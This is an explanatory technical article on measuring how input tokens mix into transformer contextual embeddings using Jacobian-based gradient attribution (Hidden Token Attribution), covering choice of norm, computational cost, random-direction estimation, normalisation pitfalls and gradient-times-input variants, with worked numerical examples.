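# Measuring how input tokens mix into contextual embeddings with gradient attribution

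## Contextual embeddings, mixing and gradients

A contextual embedding is the vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural language model computes for one position in a text at a given layer. Before the first layer, the vector represents only the word at that position. Each layer then adds information from other positions, a process called context mixing, so by the upper layers it is hard to tell how much the vector still depends on the original word. Gradient attribution quantifies this dependence by measuring how much the vector changes in response to a small change in each word's input.

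How tokens mix matters because people who interpret these networks tend to treat the vector at position 7 as if it were word 7. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that the usual pictures of attention draw lines between words, but the network computes attention between vectors that already mix several words.

### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Its English-to-French model used a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces. The network looks up a learned vector for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because nothing else in the original design distinguishes the first word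 from the fifth. BERT, the Google model Brunner and colleagues used in their experiments, adds a third vector that marks which segment of the input the token belongs to.

The sum is the input embedding $x_i$ of the token at position $i$. It has $d$ coordinates ($d = 512$ in the original transformer), as does each position's output from every layer. The contextual embedding, or hidden state, at position $i$ after layer $l$ is $e_i^l$, with $e_i^0 = x_i$.

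### One transformer layer

A layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block. In the attention block, learned matrices turn each incoming vector $e_i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, gives a score $s_{ij}$. A softmax then converts the scores for position $i$ into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

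$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

This computation is one attention head. The original transformer runs eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, and projects their combined output back to width $d$. The layer then adds the result to $e_i$. This addition, called the residual connection, carries each position's previous embedding directly into the layer's output.

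The feed-forward block takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back through another residual connection. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range by subtracting the mean of a vector's coordinates, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Vaswani and colleagues placed it after each addition. Modern models place it before each block instead (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Some, such as Meta's Llama 2, skip subtracting the mean.

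The feed-forward block and the normalisation each process one position at a time, so attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions.

The type of model determines which positions can contribute to a token's vector. BERT is an encoder designed to use both left and right context in all layers (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). GPT-like models are causal decoders. Because they predict the next token, a mask blocks later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights exactly zero. The vector at position 1 in a causal decoder therefore depends only on token 1, however deep the network. This makes average measures of mixing hard to compare between decoders and encoders without correcting for position.

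### Three words, three layers

In the sentence "The bank flooded", the word "bank" could on its own refer to a river or to a business. For simplicity, we treat each word as one token. An encoder can use "flooded" to resolve the ambiguity at position 2, because it can attend to later tokens. A causal decoder can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so position 3 is the first place it can combine the two words.

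A stripped-down layer shows how fast the mixing goes. Keep one attention head and the residual connection, drop everything else, let the values equal the incoming vectors, and fix the attention weights by hand:

| Position | Weight on "The" | Weight on "bank" | Weight on "flooded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "The" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2, "bank" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3, "flooded" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

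After one layer, the vector at position 2 is its old self plus the weighted sum:

$$e_2^1 = 0.2\,x_1 + 1.5\,x_2 + 0.3\,x_3 .$$

A second layer with the same weights applies the same recipe to vectors that are themselves mixtures, which gives

$$e_2^2 = 0.2\,e_1^1 + 1.5\,e_2^1 + 0.3\,e_3^1 = 0.65\,x_1 + 2.47\,x_2 + 0.88\,x_3 .$$

The coefficient of "bank" makes up 75 per cent of the total after the first layer, 62 per cent after the second and 55 per cent after a third. Of the 2.47 after the second layer, $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$ comes from "bank" entering the vector at position 3 in the first layer and returning to position 2 in the second. The second layer's attention weights alone show position 2 drawing on "flooded" with weight 0.3, but they do not show that part of what it receives came from "bank".

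In real layers, value matrices rotate and stretch the vectors, the feed-forward block is nonlinear, and the attention weights change when the words change. Such a network therefore has no fixed coefficients like 2.47, but it has a derivative at each input.

### The derivative of a vector with respect to a vector

If one number depends on several others, its partial derivatives give the rate at which it changes as each of them changes alone, and the gradient is the list of these rates. For a vector of outputs there is one gradient per output, and stacking them as rows gives the Jacobian. *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (2018) works through the pair $f = 3x^2y$ and $g = 2x + y^8$:

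$$J = \begin{bmatrix} 6xy & 3x^2 \\ 2 & 8y^7 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{which at } x = y = 1 \text{ is } \begin{bmatrix} 6 & 3 \\ 2 & 8 \end{bmatrix}.$$

If $x$ increases by 0.01 from there, $f$ rises by about 0.06 and $g$ by 0.02. Some papers and software write the transpose of this matrix. This makes no difference for mixing, because the usual measures of a matrix's size are the same for both.

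For a contextual embedding the outputs are the $d$ coordinates of $e_j^l$ and the inputs are the $d$ coordinates of $x_i$, so every pair of positions has its own $d \times d$ Jacobian. The chain rule supplies it. In the textbook form that *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives, the derivative of an output with respect to an input is a sum over all the intermediate variables that connect the two. In a transformer the intermediate variables are the vectors one layer down:

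$$\frac{\partial e_j^l}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k \frac{\partial e_j^l}{\partial e_k^{l-1}} \, \frac{\partial e_k^{l-1}}{\partial x_i} .$$

Each term covers the routes from token $i$ to position $j$ that pass through position $k$ just before the end. A twelve-layer encoder on a three-word sentence has $3^{11}$, or 177,147, such routes from input to output for each pair of positions. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in neural networks, adds them up without listing them. In the simplified example, the Jacobian from "bank" to position 2 after two layers, including the detour, is 2.47 times the identity matrix. In a trained network, each route contributes a matrix with both positive and negative entries, so two strong routes may partly cancel.

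The parts of the layer leave recognisable marks on the Jacobian. A residual connection contributes an identity matrix, since the old vector passes through unchanged. The feed-forward block and the normalisation contribute only where $k = j$. In a causal decoder the Jacobian is zero whenever token $i$ comes after position $j$. The attention head is the interesting case. Write $W$ for the matrix that produces the values. For $j \neq i$, the derivative of the head's output at position $i$ with respect to the incoming vector at position $j$ is

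$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial e_j} = a_{ij}\left[\, W + (v_j - o_i)\, g_{ij}^{\top} \right], \qquad g_{ij} = \frac{\partial s_{ij}}{\partial e_j} .$$

The first term is the effect usually pictured in attention. A change to the vector at $j$ changes its value, and the attention weight scales how much of that change reaches the output. The second term arises because the same change also alters the key at $j$, which redistributes the attention. This term grows with the distance between the value at $j$ and the head's current output. Two tokens with equal attention weights can therefore have quite different derivatives.

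### Gradient attribution for a class score

Gradients became a common tool for explaining deep networks through work on images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on a classifier's score for, say, "dog". They began from a linear classifier, $S(I) = w^\top I + b$, where $I$ is the image written as one long vector. There the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function:

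$$S(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0} .$$

One backward pass through the network computes $w$ for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of $w$, kept the largest across each pixel's colour channels, and displayed the result as a saliency map. Pixels with large values are those where a small change affects the score most.

They tested the maps by using them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. The network had learned only from image labels, and its boxes had an error of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which trained on object positions. This is fairly good evidence that the gradient is large on or near the object. It is weaker evidence about what the network relies on, because a classifier might well depend on the water around a boat, and a map that showed this accurately would be worse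 at locating the boat.

In text, each input token is represented by a vector, so the gradient of a score with respect to that vector has $d$ entries. According to Ferrando and colleagues, the token's attribution score is usually the norm (length) of this gradient.

### From a class score to a hidden vector

Simonyan and colleagues noted that gradient methods apply to activity in any layer of a network. But replacing the class score with a contextual embedding changes the method in several ways.

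A score is a single number, so it has one gradient per token. A contextual embedding has $d$ coordinates, so it has a full Jacobian per token, and we have to choose how to reduce that matrix to a single number. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) study the Jacobian from each input token to the final hidden state of current language models. They report that computing the full matrix takes $d$ backward passes, so they choose one direction $u$ in the hidden space and compute only $u^\top J$, which takes a single pass. If $u$ is the vector the model uses to score a particular next word, the result is the ordinary gradient of that word's score.

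The gradient of a score measures change in the hidden vector along one direction, while the full Jacobian covers all directions, including those that no later layer uses. A token can therefore change a hidden vector a lot without changing the model's prediction. The sign also loses its meaning when the target is a vector, because a token can't count for or against a vector the way a pixel can count for or against "dog". Brunner and colleagues accordingly present their use of gradients as a way to track how information mixes, and contrast it with the standard use of explaining a decision.

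### Three things "contribution" can mean

Papers on mixing speak freely of how much a token "contributes" to a vector. The word covers at least three quantities.

The Jacobian measures sensitivity, which is how far a contextual embedding would move if an input token's embedding changed slightly. Hidden Token Attribution, the method of Brunner and colleagues, converts the Jacobian's norm into a share for each token. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) argue that sensitivity explains a variation of a function but not its value. For a car detector, it shows what would make the image more or less of a car rather than what makes it a car.

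An additive decomposition writes the value of the vector as a sum of parts, one per token. In rare cases, derivatives give these parts directly. Montavon and colleagues show that in networks of rectified linear units without bias terms, multiplying each derivative by its input gives parts that sum exactly to the output. Transformers are outside that class, so decomposing their vectors requires further rules. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts with each input embedding as the only part at its own position. It then carries the parts up through the layers, holding the attention weights and feed-forward activations at their values from the original run. At every layer the parts sum exactly to the hidden state. Other exact splits are possible, because the output of a feed-forward neuron depends on all the parts together and can be divided among them in different ways. Hong and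 colleagues divide it with a softmax, and also tried alternatives. Holding the attention weights fixed also removes the second term in the attention derivative above.

The third quantity is recoverable information, or how well an observer could tell from the vector which token was there. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes strict from practical recovery. Strictly, a transformer is not invertible, because its linear maps, normalisation and attention can all send different inputs to the same output. An inverse may still exist for a restricted set of inputs, and the practical criterion is whether anyone can find it. Text is a favourable case because only some tens of thousands of vectors can occur as token embeddings, and a faint trace may be enough to tell them apart.

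A single hidden number $h$ is enough to pull the three quantities apart. Let three tokens have one-number embeddings $a$, $b$ and $c$, let the vocabulary contain only the values 1 and 2, and let

$$h = 10\min\!\left(a, \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + 10\,(b-1)(b-2) + \frac{c}{100} .$$

With all three tokens equal to 1, $h$ is 5.01.

| Token | Derivative of $h$ | Part of $h$ | Readable from $h$? |
|---|---|---|---|
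| $a$ | 0 | 5 | no |
| $b$ | −10 | 0 | no |
| $c$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |

Measuring by sensitivity gives $b$ 99.9 per cent of the total, while measuring by additive parts gives $a$ 99.8 per cent. But $h$ can only be 5.01 or 5.02, and we can determine $c$ from its value but learn nothing about $a$ or $b$.

The first term is the least artificial of the three, because saturation of this kind is common in neural networks. Vaswani and colleagues divide their attention scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions with almost no gradient. The second term is an extreme case of a general problem with words, which is that derivatives describe small changes but tokens are discrete. The derivative here describes a step from $b = 1$ to $b = 1.01$, where no token exists, while the only real replacement, from 1 to 2, leaves $h$ unchanged. The trace of $c$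 in $h$ is small, but the network can still use it, since a later layer can recover the token at full strength by subtracting 5 from $h$ and multiplying the remainder by 100.

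## Computing a token's share from the Jacobian

Brunner and colleagues calculate the shares in Hidden Token Attribution (HTA) in four steps:

1. Choose a contextual embedding $e_j^l$, the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$.
2. Compute its Jacobian with respect to every input embedding. A sentence of $n$ tokens gives $n$ matrices, each $d \times d$.
3. Reduce each matrix to a single non-negative number by taking its norm.
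4. Divide each number by the sum of all $n$ numbers.

In symbols, the contribution share of input token $i$ is

$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\left\| \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \right\|}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left\| \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \right\|} .$$

Every share lies between 0 and 1, and the shares for one contextual embedding add up to 1. The share is called the self-share when $i = j$. The sum includes every position in the input, so the markers that BERT places at the start of a text and after each sentence have shares too.

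*Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) points out that the formula works between any two vectors that the network's computation connects, so the target doesn't have to be the output of a layer. The paper takes the output of a single attention head as the target and attributes it either to the embeddings one layer down or to the model's input.

### Why a norm and no sign

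Brunner and colleagues say the natural way to tell whether an input helped or hurt a decision is to take the dot product of the token's embedding with the gradient, since this keeps the sign. They wanted the absolute contribution of each token to a hidden vector, so they used the norm of the gradient instead.

Stopping at the hidden vector also makes the shares independent of any task. Brunner and colleagues could therefore use pretrained BERT without fine-tuning it and compare the shares directly with attention weights, which don't depend on a task either.

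This is a good reason to drop the sign, but doing so hides cancellation between tokens. If two tokens have exactly opposite Jacobians, moving both embeddings by the same small amount leaves the hidden vector unchanged, yet each token receives a full share. The reason for dropping the sign also doesn't determine which norm to use.

### Earlier versions in vision and graph learning

Researchers in computer vision and graph learning had already measured mixing with derivatives. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) studies image networks in which each unit combines a small patch of the layer below, so after many layers a unit can in principle draw on a large area of the image. The paper defines the effective receptive field as the region of pixels with a non-negligible impact on the unit. It measures impact by the derivative of the unit's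 output with respect to each pixel. To compute these derivatives for the central output unit, one sets the gradient to 1 at that unit and 0 at all others, then backpropagates to the image. The analysis assumes one channel per layer, so each derivative is a single number and there is no matrix to reduce.

*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (2018) comes much closer to HTA. A graph network gives each node a vector and updates it layer by layer with the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The paper defines the influence of node $y$ on node $x$ as the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the Jacobian from $y$'s input features to $x$'s final vector. Dividing by the total over all nodes gives the influence distribution of $x$. If we treat tokens as nodes and let attention connect every pair, this method differs from HTA only in how it reduces the Jacobian to a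 single number.

The graph paper also relates influence distributions to random walks, and likens networks with residual connections to lazy walks, in which the walker sometimes stays put. The earlier "bank" example is a lazy walk. Its coefficients, divided by their total, are the probabilities for a walker who stays put half the time and otherwise moves according to the attention weights. The starting position matters less as the walk continues. With enough identical layers, the share of "bank" would settle at 44 per cent at positions 1, 2 and 3. Trained transformers have different weights in every layer, so they need not converge like this, but the example shows why depth alone tends to lower self-shares.

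Brunner and colleagues cite neither paper and describe their method as novel. The calculation was mostly familiar by then, but applying it to the hidden vectors of a pretrained language model was new.

### Which norm?

Brunner and colleagues write that they take the "$L_2$ norm" of the gradients. The derivative of one vector with respect to another is a matrix, and the term is ambiguous for matrices. In linear algebra, a norm with subscript 2 usually means the spectral norm. In machine-learning code, the L2 norm of an array of gradients usually means the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They do not appear to have publicly released attribution code that would settle the question.

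Both norms have a geometric meaning. A matrix stretches space by different factors along different perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ . The spectral norm is the largest factor, while the Frobenius norm combines all of them:

$$\|J\|_{\text{spec}} = \sigma_1, \qquad \|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} J_{ab}^2} = \sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2} .$$

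Liu and colleagues prove that, to first order, $\|v^\top J\|$ is the furthest that a unit-sized change in the input can move the hidden vector along direction $v$. The spectral norm is the largest value of $\|v^\top J\|$ over all unit directions $v$, so it describes the worst case. The Frobenius norm gives the average effect of a small input change of length $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, for which the squared movement of the hidden vector averages $\varepsilon^2 \|J\|_F^2 / d$.

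A small example makes the difference concrete. Take three tokens with two-coordinate embeddings, hold the attention weights fixed, and let the vector at position 3 after one layer be

$$e_3 = x_3 + 0.2\,W x_1 + 0.3\,W x_2 + 0.5\,W x_3, \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix $W$ reads the first coordinate of each embedding and writes it into the two output coordinates with opposite signs. The Jacobians are

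$$J_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ -0.4 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ -0.6 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad J_3 = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

For token 3, the residual connection adds the identity matrix to $0.5W$. The Frobenius norms of $J_1$, $J_2$ and $J_3$ are $\sqrt{0.32} = 0.57$, $\sqrt{0.72} = 0.85$ and $\sqrt{6} = 2.45$. The spectral norms of $J_1$ and $J_2$ equal their Frobenius norms because each matrix has only one nonzero singular value. $J_3$ has singular values of 2.29 and 0.87, so its spectral norm is 2.29, a little smaller than its Frobenius norm.

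| How the matrix becomes a number | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (self-share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 14.6% | 22.0% | 63.4% |
| Spectral norm | 15.3% | 22.9% | 61.8% |
| Sum of absolute entries, as in the graph paper | 13.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| Length of the gradient of the summed coordinates | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The top three rows nearly agree only because the matrices are so small. Suppose the vectors have 768 coordinates, the Jacobian from the token's own position is the identity matrix, and another token's Jacobian has a single nonzero singular value of 5. The self-share is then 85 per cent using Frobenius norms ($\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ and 5), but 17 per cent using spectral norms (1 and 5).

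Real transformers have some of this structure. A residual connection preserves all 768 directions of a BERT-base vector, while a single attention head reduces the vector to 64 coordinates. The Frobenius norm therefore probably gives higher self-shares than the spectral norm in such models, though how much higher depends on the trained weights. This makes self-shares hard to compare unless the norm is reported with them.

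The Frobenius norm is the better default because it counts all directions in which a token can move the hidden vector and takes much less computation to estimate. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) also specifies it for a modified version of HTA, which multiplies the derivatives by the input before taking the norm.

### The gradient of the summed coordinates

The last row of the table is an easy programming mistake to make. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation starts from a single number. If the target is a vector, TensorFlow's gradient function sums the coordinates without warning and differentiates the sum. PyTorch raises an error, which many people get past by calling `.sum()` on the vector. In both cases the result for token $i$ is $\mathbf{1}^\top J_i$, the sum of the rows of its Jacobian, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The mistake is easy to miss because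 this result has the same shape as an ordinary gradient.

In the example, tokens 1 and 2 each raise one coordinate of $e_3$ by as much as they lower the other. The sum of the coordinates doesn't change, so both tokens get a share of zero even though they move the vector. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. If we rotate the hidden space by 45 degrees, the summed gradient gives shares of 13.3, 20.0 and 66.7 per cent for the same network. Rotation doesn't change the Frobenius or spectral shares.

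BERT is a particularly bad case, because each of its layers ends in layer normalisation. Before the learned scale and shift, normalisation forces the coordinates of a vector to sum to zero whatever the input is. If the learned scale $\gamma$ were the same for every coordinate, the sum of the outputs would be constant and its gradient would be zero for every token. The computed values would be rounding errors, and dividing them by their total would turn them into plausible-looking shares. With a trained $\gamma$, the summed gradient picks up only how $\gamma$ varies from one coordinate to another:

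$$\sum_k \gamma_k \hat z_k = \sum_k (\gamma_k - \bar\gamma)\, \hat z_k ,$$

where $\hat z$ is the normalised vector and $\bar\gamma$ is the average scale. This has little to do with how strongly a token affects the vector as a whole.

### The cost of a full Jacobian

One backward pass computes the vector-Jacobian product $u^\top J_i$ for a single direction $u$ and every input token $i$. If $u$ is 1 in one coordinate and 0 in the rest, the product is one row of each $J_i$, so computing the full Jacobians takes one pass per coordinate of the contextual embedding.

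For BERT-base this means 768 backward passes for one contextual embedding. The output of a single attention head has only 64 coordinates, so the head-level analysis of Pascual and colleagues needs 64 passes per vector. Brunner and colleagues worked with 408 examples containing 21,723 tokens. Computing full Jacobians for all of these tokens after each of BERT's twelve layers takes about 200 million vector-Jacobian products.

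Liu and colleagues timed a single product for a translation prompt in a Llama 3.2 model on an NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics card. The forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027 seconds. The backward pass is this fast because they compute gradients only for the input embeddings, not for the model's parameters. The full Jacobians for one position require one backward pass per coordinate of the hidden vector, which has 2,048 or 3,072 coordinates in the two smallest Llama 3.2 models. At 0.027 seconds per pass, run one after another, they would take about 55 seconds for the smaller vector and 83 seconds for the larger.

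Modarressi and colleagues compared the speed of HTA with that of faster methods on an RTX 3070 card. Their HTA-based maps for 256 examples from SST-2, a sentiment dataset, took about two hours, or 28 seconds per example. The maps for all of their methods based on attention weights and vector norms took five seconds in total. They used HTA on only these 256 examples because of the computation it requires.

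Their maps also cover one layer at a time, from the layer's input to its output. Computing the original tokens' shares requires derivatives through every layer below the target, an average of 6.5 layers in a twelve-layer model. With the same code, complete input-level maps would probably take several times longer. The two hours depend on the implementation, though, and batching many passes can use the hardware more efficiently.

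Forward-mode differentiation needs fewer passes than backward mode to map all positions and layers. Each forward-mode pass computes how a small change in one input coordinate affects every position in every layer. A twelve-layer map of an $n$-token sentence therefore takes $768n$ forward-mode passes, compared with $12 \times 768n$ backward passes. Backward passes are better when only a few contextual embeddings are needed.

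### Estimating the norm with random directions

HTA needs only the norm of each Jacobian, and a modest number of random directions can estimate it. Let $g$ be a vector of $d$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of the matrix $gg^\top$ is then the identity, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g^\top J\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(J^\top g g^\top J\right) = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(J^\top\, \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]\, J\right) = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(J^\top J\right) = \|J\|_F^2 .$$

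Liu and colleagues do the same on the input side, averaging over random changes to a token's embedding to obtain a trace. Here the random vector is in the hidden space, so one backward pass per draw covers every input token.

For token 1 in the example, $g^\top J_1 = \big(0.4(g_1 - g_2),\ 0\big)$, and its squared length is $0.16\,(g_1 - g_2)^2$. Since $(g_1 - g_2)^2$ averages 2, the estimate averages 0.32, which equals $\|J_1\|_F^2$. Using the summed gradient is the same as always setting $g = (1, 1)$, the only direction (up to scale) for which this token's effect is zero.

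The accuracy depends on the singular values. The squared length from a single draw has variance $2\sum_k \sigma_k^4$, so the average of $K$ draws has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2} .$$

The error is largest when the matrix has only one nonzero singular value. In that case, fifty draws give an error of 20 per cent in the squared norm, or roughly 10 per cent in the norm. They need about one fifteenth of the passes that the exact calculation needs in BERT-base. If all 768 singular values are equal, a single draw gives an error of 5 per cent in the squared norm.

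Shares are often more accurate than the norms they come from, because all tokens use the same draws. $J_1$ and $J_2$ in the example are multiples of each other, so every draw gives their ratio exactly. Comparing the estimates with the exact shares for a few sentences is still a useful check before relying on a particular $K$.

The estimate gives the squared norm, so we have to take the square root before dividing by the total. Otherwise, the example's shares become 4.5, 10.2 and 85.2 per cent, and the vector appears far less mixed than it is under HTA's definition.

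The spectral norm takes more computation to estimate. The direction that the Jacobian stretches most differs between tokens, so the usual iterative methods for finding it need separate passes for each token.

### Where the derivative starts and ends

Brunner et al. and Pascual et al. both differentiate with respect to the full input embedding, which includes the position and segment vectors. Differentiating with respect to the token embedding alone would give the same Jacobian, and therefore the same shares, because the added vectors are fixed. The choice matters only for variants that multiply the derivative by the input.

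Normalisation is different. BERT normalises the sum before passing it to the first layer, and both definitions leave open which side of that step the derivative starts from. If $z_i$ is the vector after normalisation, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial e_j^l}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial e_j^l}{\partial z_i}\, N_i, \qquad N_i = \frac{1}{s_i}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{d} - \frac{\hat x_i \hat x_i^\top}{d}\right),$$

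where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the coordinates of $x_i$, and $\hat x_i$ is $x_i$ after subtracting the mean and dividing by $s_i$. The factor $1/s_i$ differs between tokens and so does not cancel in the shares. If two tokens have equal Jacobians after normalisation but standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, starting before normalisation gives them shares of roughly 67 and 33 per cent.

Starting from the sum follows the written definition most closely. Starting after normalisation puts every token on a similar scale, which may be better for measuring mixing in the layers themselves. In the Hugging Face Transformers library, BERT's `inputs_embeds` argument enters before normalisation, while `hidden_states[0]` comes after it. This choice doesn't arise in Llama models, which encode position inside the attention calculation and pass the token embedding straight to the first layer.

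A similar choice arises at the output. BERT's layer outputs are already normalised. Models that normalise before each block leave the vectors between layers unnormalised and apply a final normalisation after the last layer. Liu and colleagues place their target after this final step, which multiplies every token's Jacobian on the left by the same matrix. Any common scale cancels in the shares, but the learned $\gamma$ weights some coordinates more than others, so the shares can still change.

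### A short implementation

The following pseudocode computes exact Frobenius shares for one contextual embedding, or estimates them if the user supplies a number of random draws:

```
function shares(tokens, j, l, K = none):
    x = input_embeddings(tokens)         # n rows of d numbers
    e = run_layers(x, up_to = l)[j]      # the target vector

    if K is none:
        directions = the d unit vectors
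    else:
        directions = K standard normal vectors, each divided by sqrt(K)

    total = n zeros
    for u in directions:
        G = vector_jacobian_product(e, x, u)    # row i is u^T J_i
        total = total + sum_over_columns(G * G)

    norms = sqrt(total)
    return norms / sum(norms)
```

The loop adds up squares as it goes, so the program never has to store a full Jacobian. Dropout must be off because it randomly sets parts of the vectors to zero, which would change the shares from run to run. The derivative must also be with respect to the embedding at each position, not the model's embedding table, where a word that occurs twice has a single entry and its two gradients would be added together.

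We can check the computed shares against simple cases with known answers. At layer 0 the self-share must be 1, and in a causal decoder every token after position $j$ must have a share of exactly zero. To check the derivatives themselves, we can add a small random vector $\delta$ to input embedding $i$, run the model again, and compare the change in $e_j^l$ with $J_i\,\delta$. The two should agree more closely as $\delta$ shrinks, until rounding error dominates.

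## Choosing a variant of the score

The Jacobian norm does not account for what a token's embedding contains. Two tokens with the same Jacobian get the same share, even if one token's embedding is zero in the coordinates the network uses. Multiplying the derivative by the input corrects this, but in transformers it creates a problem at the normalisation layers.

### Multiplying by the input

In the modified HTA of Modarressi and colleagues, the score of position $i$ in one layer for position $j$ in the next is

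$$c_{j \leftarrow i}^{l} = \left\| \frac{\partial e_j^l}{\partial e_i^{l-1}} \odot e_i^{l-1} \right\|_F .$$

The operator $\odot$ multiplies each column of the Jacobian by the matching coordinate of the vector. This form was chosen because gradient × input had been more faithful than the plain gradient in earlier comparisons.

The ordinary product $J_i x_i$ looks similar but gives a vector instead of a matrix. In the three-token example from the previous section, let $x_1 = (1,0)$, $x_2 = (0,1)$ and $x_3 = (1,1)$.

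| Token | $J_i x_i$ | Share by length of $J_i x_i$ | Share by HTA × input | Share by plain HTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, −0.4) | 22.0% | 18.8% | 14.6% |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 0% | 0% | 22.0% |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 78.0% | 81.2% | 63.4% |

The three vectors add up to exactly $e_3 = (2.4, -0.4)$. Token 2's share drops from 22 per cent to zero because the matrix $W$ uses only the first coordinate of each embedding, and that coordinate is zero in $x_2$. Changing it would change $e_3$, but $x_2$ contributes nothing to $e_3$ at its current value.

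A coordinate can carry information even when its value is zero. If the first coordinate were 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, $e_3$ would depend on token 2 being singular, and multiplying the gradient by the input would miss this dependence.

The two products give different results for token 3. The second row of $J_3$ is $(-1, 1)$, so the two coordinates of $x_3$ cancel in $J_3 x_3$. HTA × input squares the entries before adding them, which prevents the cancellation. Squaring also makes the result depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the input space by 45 degrees and adjust the weights so that the network computes the same function, the HTA × input shares become 13.3, 20.0 and 66.7 per cent, but the vectors $J_i x_i$ don't change.

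The ordinary product also takes much less computation. One forward-mode pass, started with $x_i$ at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, gives token $i$'s vector for every position in every layer. A sentence of $n$ tokens therefore needs $n$ passes, while computing the full Jacobians in BERT-base needs $768n$. For this reason, I would generally prefer $J_i x_i$ to HTA × input, provided the parts add up to the hidden vector.

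### When the parts add up

In the example they do, because the attention weights are fixed and $e_3$ is a linear function of the inputs. Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions gives the general condition. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number $t$ multiplies its output by $t^k$:

$$e(t x_1, \dots, t x_n) = t^k\, e(x_1, \dots, x_n) .$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

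$$\sum_i J_i x_i = k\, e(x_1, \dots, x_n) .$$

Gradient-times-input scores add up to the output when the function is homogeneous of degree $k = 1$. Linear maps without a bias and rectified linear units both have degree 1. The product of two inputs has degree 2, so its scores add up to twice the output. No input multiplies a bias, so the scores for $Wx + b$ add up to $Wx$ and omit $b$.

Layer normalisation has degree 0, apart from its bias and the small constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero. Doubling a vector doubles both its deviations from the mean and its standard deviation, so the normalised vector stays the same. The parts therefore add up to zero.

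Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out the size of this effect for a scalar output $f$. They define the relevance of a vector as its dot product with the gradient of $f$, and call a layer conservative if the total relevance is the same before and after it. For normalisation they obtain

$$\text{relevance before} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \times \text{relevance after} .$$

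BERT uses $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$. With a variance of 1, about a trillionth of the relevance gets through.

The choice of where to start the derivative matters a great deal. If we start before BERT normalises the input embeddings, $J_i x_i$ is zero for every token and every hidden vector, and the shares are little more than rounding error. This failure is harder to see with HTA × input, because the columns of its matrix can be large even though they sum to zero.

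Llama models have no normalisation at that point, but they normalise the embeddings before the first attention block. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, doubling another token's embedding therefore doesn't change what that block receives from it. Every other token's part is then zero after the first layer, and the self-share is 100 per cent however much attention has mixed the tokens.

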